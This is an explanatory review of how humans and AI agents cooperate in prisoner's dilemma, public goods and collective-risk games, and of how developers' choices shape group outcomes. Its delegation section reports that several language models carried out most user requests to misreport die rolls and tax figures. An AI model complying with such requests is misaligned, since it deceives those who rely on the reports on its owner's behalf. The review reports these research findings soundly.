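# Cooperation among different AI agents in group games, and how developers' choices shape it

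## The games, the human types and what a developer decides

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with a prompt, that chooses actions for itself or for someone else. When agents from several developers meet in one market or draw on one shared resource, they can face a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Economists have long studied such dilemmas by having people play a small set of games for money, and researchers now test language models with the same games. They want to learn whether agents fall into the same types of player that economists found among people, and how far a group's result depends on what a developer or deployer decides in advance. A developer is the organisation that trains a model and sets its default behaviour, and a deployer is the person or firm that picks a model, instructs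 it and puts it to use.

### Two players: the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, with payoffs used in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022), each player gets 500 if both cooperate and 200 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 600 and the cooperator gets 90. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (600 instead of 500 against a cooperator, 200 instead of 90 against a defector). But if both players reason this way, each gets 200 when they could have had 500. Textbooks write the four payoffs as T for the temptation to defect, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator. The game is a dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

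When a game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in a later round. How much this matters depends on whether the players know when the game ends. Suppose they know there are ten rounds. Nobody can respond to a defection in round ten, so a player who cares only about earnings defects. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, and the same player defects in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round, however long the game is, provided that both players are selfish, both reason correctly and each knows this about the other.

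The argument does not apply when players don't know which round is last. If another round follows each one with probability p, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects, the expected payoff from continued cooperation is R/(1 − p). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + pP/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the payoffs above, this threshold is 100/400, so a one-in-four chance of another round is enough. In another game from the same experiment, T is 800 and P is 400, and the threshold rises to 0.75. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium in both games, so an open-ended game makes cooperation possible for selfish players but does not guarantee it.

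People only partly follow backward induction. In the experiment reported in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people each played 400 ten-round games. Most settled on a threshold rule, cooperating with a cooperative partner up to some round and defecting from then on. With experience, the threshold moved earlier, as the theory predicts. But a sizeable minority kept cooperating to the end as long as their partners did.

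### Larger groups: the public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many of them, g, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among all n players, including those who put in nothing. Player i earns

payoff of i = e − gᵢ + (m/n) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

Each token a player contributes returns m/n tokens to that player and m tokens to the group in total. The game is a social dilemma if m/n < 1 and m > 1, that is, if 1 < m < n.

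Suppose five players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. Each contributed token returns 0.32 to its giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Each player gives either everything or nothing, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Free-riders | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – | 160 |
| 1 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 148 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 39.2 | 136 |
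| 3 | 12.8 | 32.8 | 124 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 112 |
| 5 | – | 20 | 100 |

In every row of the table, a player who switches from contributing to free-riding gains 13.6 tokens and reduces the payoff of each of the other four by 6.4, so the group's total falls by 12. With one free-rider, the contributors each get 25.6 tokens, which is still more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. With two free-riders, they each get 19.2, which is less than 20. The group as a whole still has more than it would if nobody contributed, 136 tokens against 100, but the surplus goes to the two free-riders.

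As in the two-player game, backward induction rules out contributing when players know which round is last, but cooperation can hold when they don't. Suppose all five contribute until somebody stops, and nobody contributes after that. Each player then does at least as well by contributing as by stopping if the chance of another round is at least 13.6/25.6, or about 0.53. The threat is cruder than with two players, though, because someone who withholds tokens to punish a free-rider also withholds them from the other contributors.

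### The types found among people

People's behaviour in these games does not match the selfish prediction, and it varies a good deal from person to person. Contributions usually start well above zero and then fall over the rounds. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, looked for the cause in how individuals respond to one another. Their 44 subjects, students in Zurich from fields other than economics, played once in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token (a multiplier of 1.6 again). Each subject chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a 21-row table showing how much he or she would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die then picked one member of each group whose table counted, while the ordinary contribution counted for the other three, so any entry could cost real money. Because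 nobody played a second round, subjects could not be giving to earn a reputation, and a purely selfish subject should enter 21 zeros.

Thirteen subjects, about 30%, were free-riders, who did exactly that. Half of the 44 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these matched the others exactly, and most of the rest deviated in their own favour. Just 11.9% of all the conditional cooperators' entries were above what the others had given. Six subjects, or 14%, had hump-shaped tables: they roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted no category.

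Fischbacher and colleagues used these tables to explain the decline. Free-riders lower the average contribution, conditional cooperators follow it down, and their bias in their own favour lowers it further. For example, one free-rider might play the five-player game with four people who each give exactly what the others gave on average in the previous round. If those four start by giving all 20 tokens, they give 15 in the second round, 11.25 in the third and 1.5 in the tenth. If there is no free-rider but all five players give only 90% of the average they saw, their contributions still fall to about 7.7 by the tenth round.

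The typology was based on only 44 students, but later studies found the same pattern. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and tightened the definitions of the types, which earlier studies had applied inconsistently. Conditional cooperators were again the most common type, free-riders were frequent, and people who give a substantial fixed amount whatever the others do were very rare. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the shares in that review at 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free-riders.

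The shares depend on the method as well as on the people. The same 2026 paper classified 2,938 participants by their first-round contribution alone. It counted everyone who gave between 10% and 90% of the endowment as a conditional cooperator, which put 58.4% in that group. The match between this figure and the review's means little, because a single contribution cannot show whether the person would have given less if the group had. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) used a better test, classifying players in 134 Honduran villages by how they adjusted to their group over repeated rounds. It found 48.4% conditional cooperators and 8.5% free-riders, and put 40% in a residual category.

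Two studies tested whether a person's type stays the same when the game changes. In *Conditional cooperation*, Eichenseer and Moser (2019) had 232 Americans play a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player responds to the first player's move. Of those who cooperated conditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, 93.3% also did so in the public goods game. Of those who always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, only 34.6% were free-riders in the public goods game. One possible reason is that some people misunderstand the public goods game, which is more complicated, and look generous by mistake. Gächter and colleagues used eight versions of a single game, changing only the payoffs. Just 26% of their 138 participants answered the same way every time, half of them as free-riders and half as conditional cooperators. The others cooperated less when defecting gained them more,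 and cooperated more when defecting did the other player more harm.

So a type is best read as a summary of how someone responds in one game with one set of payoffs. This caution also applies to AI agents, which researchers have since given the same labels.

### What happens when the types are mixed

If conditional cooperators give less because of free-riders, separating the two should stop the decline. Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with 92 people at the University of Trento. In a first session, the participants filled in a contribution table, made 24 choices between ways of dividing money with a stranger, played 20 paid rounds of a public goods game in random groups of four, and answered a questionnaire. The experimenters classified each person by combining the four results, with a weight of 40% for the repeated game and 20%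 for each of the others. They counted 29 free-riders, 32 conditional cooperators (whom they call reciprocators), 17 cooperators who gave generously more or less regardless of what others did, and 14 people whose behaviour was too erratic to classify. A week later the participants played 20 more rounds, most of them now in groups of their own type. They knew that the groups had changed but not how they had been chosen.

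| Type | Average contribution in mixed groups (of 20) | Average in groups of their own type |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 10.38 | 18.66 |
| Cooperators | 14.58 | 16.45 |
| Erratic players | 8.74 | 10.10 |
| Free-riders | 4.17 | 2.26 |
| All | 9.53 | 12.49 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the conditional cooperators, who among themselves gave almost everything until round 16 and then cut their contributions to about 12 tokens in the last few rounds. The late drop suggests that they anticipated the end of the game. Burlando and Guala think such players probably do not carry backward induction to its conclusion.

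Sorting players by type changed their earnings a lot, and free-riding was profitable only in groups that also included cooperators. Each contributed token returned 0.5 to every member, so when everyone in a group gave g tokens, each member earned 20 + g. That came to about 38.7 tokens a round for the conditional cooperators and 22.3 for the free-riders. In the mixed groups, assuming that the other three members gave the overall average, a conditional cooperator earned about 29 and a free-rider about 32.

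It seems that no comparison group came back after a week to be reshuffled at random, so some of the rise could come from the fresh start. Burlando and Guala reply that experience normally lowers contributions, which would make their estimate too low. A perhaps more convincing reply is that the types moved in opposite directions, which a fresh start alone would be unlikely to cause. One leftover group of three conditional cooperators and a free-rider kept up a decent level of cooperation, though below that of the pure groups. A single free-rider therefore does not always bring a group down, but this evidence comes from only one group.

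The result of any mixed group is therefore not the average of its members' dispositions. Conditional cooperators, the largest class in most samples, gave half of their tokens in one setting and nearly all in the other, with the same rules and payoffs.

### Where differences between agents come from

Developers choose their agents' types, whereas nobody chooses the types of the people who turn up at a laboratory. Developers can make this choice in four places.

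One decision is the objective, the quantity that the agent's choices are supposed to increase. The deployer usually sets it on behalf of whoever the agent plays for, but a developer who trains an agent on a game score also sets it. In the five-player game, an agent that counts only its own tokens keeps them all, because each token it contributes returns only 0.32 to it. An agent that counts the group's total contributes them all, because each contributed token returns 1.6 to the group. An agent in between contributes if it values a token in another player's hands at more than about 0.53 of one in its own.

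The developer trains the model, which gives it tendencies before anyone has described a game to it. A deployer can alter these only by training the model further or choosing a different one. Instructions are the text that sets out how the agent should behave in a particular case. They come mostly from the deployer, sometimes on top of standing instructions from the developer. Training and instructions can conflict, as when a model has a strong habit of sharing but the deployer tells it to maximise its own earnings. Experiments are needed to find out which has more influence on the agent's behaviour.

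With a fixed rule, the developer specifies what the agent does, such as "give what the others gave on average last round", and the agent follows the rule even when circumstances change. Suppose contributions in a group of such agents have fallen to zero, and the multiplier then rises from 1.6 to 6. Each token now returns 1.2 to its giver, so even an agent with the most selfish objective would contribute everything, but the agents with the matching rule still give nothing because the others gave nothing last round.

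These differences are hard to identify from behaviour. Twenty-one zeros in a contribution table could come from a selfish objective, training, an instruction or a script, and only an experiment that changes one of these while holding the others fixed can tell them apart. A human free-rider affects one group, but a developer whose training inclines a model to keep its tokens puts a free-rider into every group where a deployer uses that model without correcting it. In the five-player game, two free-riders are enough to leave the contributors worse off than if nobody had given anything.

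## People who write or choose an agent to play for them

Long before language models, people wrote programs to play these games for them. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for the repeated game, and played the programs against each other. Each entrant was both developer and deployer, and had to commit to a strategy without knowing what the others would write. In later experiments, ordinary people chose or instructed an agent, and researchers compared the results with those of people who played for themselves.

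### Axelrod's tournaments

Fourteen programs entered the first tournament. Each one played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated got 600 points each and two that always defected got 200. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points over all matches.

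Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, which makes it a two-player version of a conditional cooperator who matches others exactly. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner, because it defects only after the partner has defected. It also never finishes more than five points behind, because a partner who wants to return to cooperation has to cooperate once while tit-for-tat is still defecting, which gives the five points back. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), retaliated, forgave, and was clear enough for the other side to understand.

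The eight nice programs took the first eight places, but niceness cannot explain why tit-for-tat came first among them, because nice programs all get about 600 points from each other. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprinted the full table of scores (this is Amnon Rapoport, not the author of tit-for-tat). Adding up the scores by type of opponent shows where the top three programs differed.

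| Points against | Tit-for-tat | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight nice programs | 4,790 | 4,793 | 4,790 |
| Graaskamp's program | 597 | 310 | 433 |
| Downing's program | 597 | 601 | 158 |
| The other five | 1,584 | 1,803 | 1,907 |
| Total | 7,568 | 7,507 | 7,288 |

Tit-for-tat did worse than both of its rivals against the last five opponents. It won because it scored almost full marks against Graaskamp's and Downing's programs, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". If Graaskamp had not entered, the second-place program would have won by more than 200 points.

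Rapoport and colleagues also changed the tournament's format. When only the eight nice programs played each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place. When they split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the group winners to a final, tit-for-tat won 11% of the 756,756 possible tournaments and the original runner-up won 30%. If programs had been ranked by matches won, tit-for-tat would have come last with none.

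The second tournament is better evidence for tit-for-tat. Its 63 programs included entries from the general public, and the entrants had read an analysis of the first tournament. They didn't know how long a match would last, so they could not plan a defection for the final round. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the new programs would have beaten tit-for-tat in the first tournament's field, but tit-for-tat won again in the new field.

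Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, since some programs make random choices and the result varies. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in the original, won about 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape from a series of mutual defections, and it checks every 25 rounds whether its partner is random or mostly defects. Knight and colleagues also added newer programs, and they conclude that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which is hard to beat as long as the original entries make up most of the field. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a much more varied field of 176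 strategies, in which tit-for-tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other defects in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating, and they take turns defecting until another accident occurs. Each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they got by cooperating.

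The tournaments show that a policy's payoff depends on which other policies are in use, which a developer often cannot know in advance. The tournaments therefore don't identify a best policy for a developer to build in.

### Delegation in a collective-risk game

Axelrod's entrants were mostly experts, and he had no comparison group of people who played for themselves. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) included such a group in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a study mainly of university students in Brussels. In their collective-risk game, six players contribute to a shared target over ten rounds. If the group misses the target, each player has a 90% chance of losing the money they have kept. Each player can give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, and the group just reaches the target if everyone gives 2 every round.

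In one condition, each participant picked one of five agents. Three of these gave a fixed amount every round, either 0, 2 or 4 units. A "reciprocal" agent contributed only if the other five players had together given at least 10 units in the previous round, and a "compensator" contributed only if they had given 10 or less. Participants saw the agents' rules labeled with neutral letters instead of these names. In another condition, participants programmed an agent themselves by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and its response when the others gave more than, less than or exactly that threshold. Participants could not change an agent once the game had started. In a further condition, three people played with three agents taken from successful groups in the programming condition, without being told which players were agents.

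| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (66.7%) |
| Six agents that participants chose | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents that participants programmed | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (68.8%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device. A person who plays round by round may start generously, then stop contributing after feeling betrayed by someone who gives less. A person who delegates has to plan the whole game in advance and cannot react in anger. Consistent with this account, participants chose the free-riding agent less often, and the reciprocal and most generous agents more often, than a model based on human play had predicted. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version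 of the study, reports a survey in which most participants said they had tried to maximise the group's chance of success.

The agents that participants programmed only partly matched the types found among human players. Of these agents, 41% compensated, giving more when the others gave less, while only 10.4% were reciprocal and 8.3% never contributed. In the public goods games described earlier, conditional cooperators were the largest group. The difference probably comes from the target, because a contribution is worth most when the group would otherwise fall short.

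The evidence that delegating groups succeed more often is weak. In total, 20 of the 23 delegating groups reached the target, against 8 of the 12 groups of people who played for themselves. A Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.2, so chance could easily explain the gap. The groups who played for themselves also came from a separate experiment. Payoffs were more unequal with agents, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

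A larger study by the same team did not find the benefit. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had 115 groups of four play a similar game with a 50% risk of loss. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that used agents (59%) reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves (84%). Most of this difference came from games in which players could give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units a round, where 91% of the groups without agents succeeded, compared with about half of those with agents. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4 units, the success rates did not differ significantly.

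The groups that delegated were at least as generous as those that didn't. Their members contributed in more of the rounds, and with three contribution levels the groups gave about 92 units on average towards a target of 80. But some groups gave far too much and others too little, because nobody could adjust an agent as the total came in. Although this commitment stops people from giving up in anger, it also stops them from making up a shortfall. Delegation did help after a failure. When the researchers unexpectedly announced a second game and let participants reprogram their agents, those whose group had failed raised their contributions. Among groups without agents, those that had failed tended to give less than those that had succeeded.

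Terrucha and colleagues think smaller groups, lower risk and a finer choice of contributions may explain why their results differ from those of 2022. A developer can set some of the conditions, such as how finely an agent divides its contributions and whether its owner can step in during the game.

### How the interface changes what people ask for

Delegation can also make people behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 participants ten die rolls each and paid them according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and the experimenters varied how these participants instructed it.

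With one interface, participants wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 3. With another, they chose whether to train the machine on a dataset of honest reports, one with some inflated reports or one with only sixes. With the third, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
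|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if 3, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The categories are not fully comparable, since only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, compared with one of three datasets. But the main findings held when the team analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

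Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language, and the effect on requests was smaller in this case. In a further experiment, about 25% of written instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules, and people did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. In the die-roll task and a similar one about taxes, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. With every other reminder tested in the die-roll task, three of the four models still mostly complied with requests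 to cheat.

Comparing these results with those of 2022 doesn't show whether delegation makes people better or worse, because the two experiments measure different things. In the collective-risk game, an agent that contributes also protects its owner's money, and the other players depend on its contributions. In the die-roll task there is no group, and cheating always pays. The interfaces also differed, as the participants in Brussels saw or wrote exact rules, which led to the least cheating of the three machine interfaces in the die-roll task. Neither experiment tested whether people would contribute less to a group if they could turn a dial towards their own profit, though the die-roll results give some reason to expect it. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim ignorance of what the machine will do.

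### Control and cooperation in delegation games

An agent that cheats at its owner's request is obedient, and a group of obedient agents can still do badly. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a model that separates these problems. Each person, called a principal, hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play a game. The model gives every outcome two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. A failure of control occurs when an agent does not serve its principal, and a failure of cooperation occurs when the agents do badly together, even if each serves its own principal well. Either failure can come from what the agents want or from what they are able to do, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

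- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, after putting both on the same scale. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability measures how well an agent responds to what the others do. It is 1 for the best available response and 0 for the worst.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares about everybody's total payoff.
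- Collective capability measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible average payoff the agents manage to close.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion lowers that value for each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

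| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| First car: motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car: beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the beach road instead, they would average 4. If the passengers want exactly what their cars want, control is perfect, but collective capability is 0 because the cars have closed none of the gap between 3 and 4. If the cars took turns on the beach road over many trips, each would average 4 and collective capability would be 1. That is still less than 6, the payoff each would get if both could have the motorway to themselves. More skill could not close this remaining gap, which comes from imperfect collective alignment.

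Now suppose the second passenger values the beach road at 6 and the motorway at 2, but the second car's objective stays the same. Both cars still take the motorway, and after congestion the passengers get 3 and −1. This is a failure of control. Correcting the second car's objective would send it to the beach road, which would remove the congestion and give both passengers 6.

Sourbut and colleagues combine the measures in an upper bound on how far the principals' average payoff falls below the best possible:

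loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term grows as individual alignment (IA) falls, with more weight on principals who have more at stake (m̂ᵢ). K is a constant that depends on the measure of distance between preferences. In the brackets, w* is the agents' best possible average payoff, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the lowest their average can fall once agents make mistakes. CC is collective capability, and r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale. The remainder R is zero if that conversion is the same for everyone. When the passengers' preferences match their cars' and both cars take the motorway, every term is zero except (1 − 0) × (4 − 3), so the bound is 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose on average.

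In the five-player public goods game from earlier, collective capability is 0 if nobody contributes and 0.6 if three of the five agents do. Those three end up worse off than if nobody had contributed, but the score doesn't show this because it depends only on the average payoff.

The model also has no separate role for a developer whose language model serves several principals at once, because each principal has their own agent.

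## Fixed rules for AI agents: an evolutionary model and experiments

A developer or regulator can set one rule for many agents at once. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, modelled how such a rule affects the people who share groups with the agents. They compared three policies, and people in the model became more cooperative only when agents copied a person's behaviour. Other researchers have tried similar fixed rules on real people and on language models.

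### Three policies in one model

The model has 1,024 simulated players, who represent people. Each player starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. They play the public goods game in groups of five, each with one central player and k = 4 neighbours. A player who cooperates contributes 1 to the pool. The multiplier, called m earlier, is r here.

Every player takes the central position in five games per generation, and only the central player's payoff counts. Players who earn more tend to leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Occasionally a copy mutates and gets a new random probability of cooperating. Hintze and Adami ran the model for 10,000 generations at a time to see which values of r lead players to cooperate.

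Agents replace a share ρ of the central player's neighbours, but never the central player. The three policies differ in what these agents do:

- Under mandatory cooperation, every agent always contributes.
- Under player control, each player has a second evolving probability, which sets how often the agents around that player contribute. The agents pay for their own contributions.
- Under copying, the agents contribute with the same probability as the central player.

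### Why mandatory cooperation and player control don't change the players

As in the game described earlier, a contribution of 1 returns r/(k + 1) to the player who makes it, whatever the others do. In a group of five, a player therefore gains by contributing only if r is above 5. Mandatory cooperation adds contributing neighbours, which benefits contributors and free-riders equally. In the simulations, players started to cooperate at the same value of r whether there were many agents or none. Total cooperation still rose in proportion to the number of agents, because the agents themselves contributed.

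When players control the agents, each agent that contributes adds r/(k + 1) to the central player's payoff, and the agent, not the player, bears the cost. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who could program other cars to give way at a motorway ramp and would lose nothing by their waiting. Players evolved to make their agents contribute as soon as there were any. But a player's own contribution still returned only r/(k + 1), so players themselves kept defecting below the old threshold.

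The study appeared in the journal *npj Complexity* in 2026. According to a Michigan State University press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, player control "actually made the situation worse", but the preprint doesn't support this. In its simulations, player control did not change the players' threshold, and it added contributions from the agents. The release also refers to "human players", although every player in the study is simulated.

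### The threshold when agents copy

Under copying, the central player's choice also decides what the agents do. If the central player contributes, so do all ρk agents, and if not, none of them do. The other (1 − ρ)k neighbours are players who decide for themselves, and a share x of them contribute. The central player earns

r[1 + ρk + (1 − ρ)kx]/(k + 1) − 1 by cooperating, and
r(1 − ρ)kx/(k + 1) by defecting.

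The terms with x cancel when one payoff is subtracted from the other, which leaves r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1) − 1. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

The preprint gives the same threshold, but the inequality just before it lacks the factor r in the defector's payoff. Without that factor, the inequality depends on how many of the other neighbours contribute, and it does not simplify to the threshold until r is restored. The mistake seems to be only in the write-up, since the simulations agree with the final formula.

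The table shows the threshold for groups of five. The last column applies the same reasoning to the five-player game from the beginning, where the multiplier is 1.6.

| Share of neighbours that are copying agents (ρ) | Lowest r at which contributing pays | Return to the player per token contributed when r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
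| 1 | 1 | 1.60 |

A player still loses 0.04 on each token contributed when two of the four neighbours are copying agents. When three are, the player gains 0.28 per token, so even a completely selfish player would contribute everything.

Copying makes an even bigger difference in large groups. In a group of 101 people, contributing is worthwhile only if r is at least 101. If a quarter of each player's neighbours copy, the threshold falls to 101/26, or about 3.9.

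### How far the result depends on the assumptions

In the model, agents know the central player's probability of cooperating and act on it in the same game. Real agents would usually have to rely on the player's earlier moves. Suppose that agents copy the player's previous move and that another round follows with probability p. A contribution then returns r/(k + 1) immediately and an expected pρk × r/(k + 1) in the next round, so the threshold becomes (k + 1)/(pρk + 1). If half the neighbours are agents and p is 0.5, the threshold is 2.5 instead of the model's 1.67. In a round that everyone knows is the last, the threshold returns to 5.

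Mistakes also weaken the effect, as Hintze and Adami acknowledge. If each agent does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time, a player's choice has 80% as much influence on the agents. At that error rate, with half the neighbours copying, the threshold would be 1.92.

A bigger problem is whom to copy. The model scores one central player at a time, and all the agents in that game copy that player. In a real group, several people need a reason to contribute at once, and an agent can't copy all of them if they disagree. It could match their average. In a group with h people and a agents, a token from one person raises the average by 1/h and each agent's contribution by the same amount. That person gets back

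r/(h + a) × (1 + a/h) = r/h.

When agents match the average, contributing is worthwhile only if r is at least h, the number of people in the group. With three people and two agents, the threshold is 3, compared with 1.67 if both agents copy a single person. Agents that match the average still help, but only enough to make the threshold the same as in a group without agents.

The model leaves out the agents' own payoffs, though somebody would have to pay for their contributions. In a group of five with two copying agents and r = 2, the central player is above the threshold and contributes, so both agents contribute too. Each agent's token returns only 0.4 to its owner. An owner whose agent kept the token would be 0.6 better off, because the other agent responds only to the central player. The policy therefore solves the players' dilemma but creates one for the owners, since each would prefer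 other people's agents to copy while their own free-rides.

Hintze and Adami assume that a government could require agents to copy, which would avoid this problem. They don't show that any developer or deployer would choose a copying agent without such a rule. They mention that a car maker might program its cars to be especially considerate to cars of the same brand, as advertising, but the model doesn't include this motive.

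Conditional agents can do well even when their own payoffs count, if they are more careful about when they contribute. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) modelled players who contribute only if at least j others in their group cooperate. In a group of size G, the critical multiplier for such a player is G − j, so a player in a group of five who contributes only if all four others cooperate needs a multiplier of only 1. When these players, unconditional cooperators and defectors each started with a third of the population, the defectors died out even with a multiplier close to 1. Being conditional benefits these players individually, because they avoid contributing to a pool that free-riders share. Hintze and Adami's agents don't have this protection, because they contribute whenever the central player does, even if everyone else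 free-rides.

#### Whether people imitate the agents

Players in Hintze and Adami's model descend only from other players, so they cannot imitate agents. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, let simulated people imitate both agents and each other. In their model, people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and then compare their payoff with that of another person or an agent. They are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs, and a parameter called the intensity of selection sets how much the difference in payoffs matters.

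"Samaritan" agents in this model always cooperate. "Discriminatory" agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and the model assumes they can tell the two apart. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Samaritan agents don't change the incentive to defect, since a defector saves c with every partner, which agrees with what Hintze and Adami found for mandatory cooperation. But Samaritan agents also give people permanent cooperators to copy, and this can be enough to spread cooperation if people give little weight to earnings.

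Discriminatory agents change the incentive directly, because a cooperator earns b − c from each of them and a defector earns nothing. If they make up a share α of a large population, cooperating earns more than defecting when αb > c. If the benefit b is three times the cost c, discriminatory agents must make up more than a third of the population.

Booker and colleagues found that Samaritan agents produced more cooperation when the intensity of selection was low, and Discriminatory agents when it was high. A regulator's choice between the two rules would therefore depend on whether people learn mainly from example or from results. The model can't show which they do. The paper's journal version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner’s dilemma through Discriminatory and Samaritan* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), more cautiously calls the players "human-like agents".

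#### Whether more agents are always better

In Hintze and Adami's formula, every additional copying agent lowers the threshold. The model mixes the whole population in each generation, so a successful player's strategy can spread anywhere. Hintze and Adami do not expect a network to overturn their findings, since network structure tends to favour cooperation. But Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) found in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation* that a network can have too many agents.

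In the model, people play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network and imitate only their human neighbours. Agents occupy random positions. One kind of agent resembles tit-for-tat in that it gives cooperators the payoff for mutual cooperation and defectors the payoff for mutual defection. In a network of 800 positions where everyone had four neighbours, cooperation was most common when agents held about 40% to 50% of the positions. Above that share, the agents separated people from each other, so cooperation had fewer ways to spread.

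Fu and colleagues' formula implies that far fewer agents can make cooperation more common than defection. With the payoffs in that simulation, the formula gives a threshold of about 5% of the positions for tit-for-tat-like agents and about 17% for "neutral" agents, which give everyone a payoff of zero. Neutral agents help by keeping cooperators and defectors apart. The formula assumes that payoffs only weakly influence whom people imitate, so these percentages are best taken as an illustration.

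### Scripted agents in groups of people

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested three simple rules for bots playing with real people. In their online experiment, 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and the multiplier was 1.5, so each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every member.

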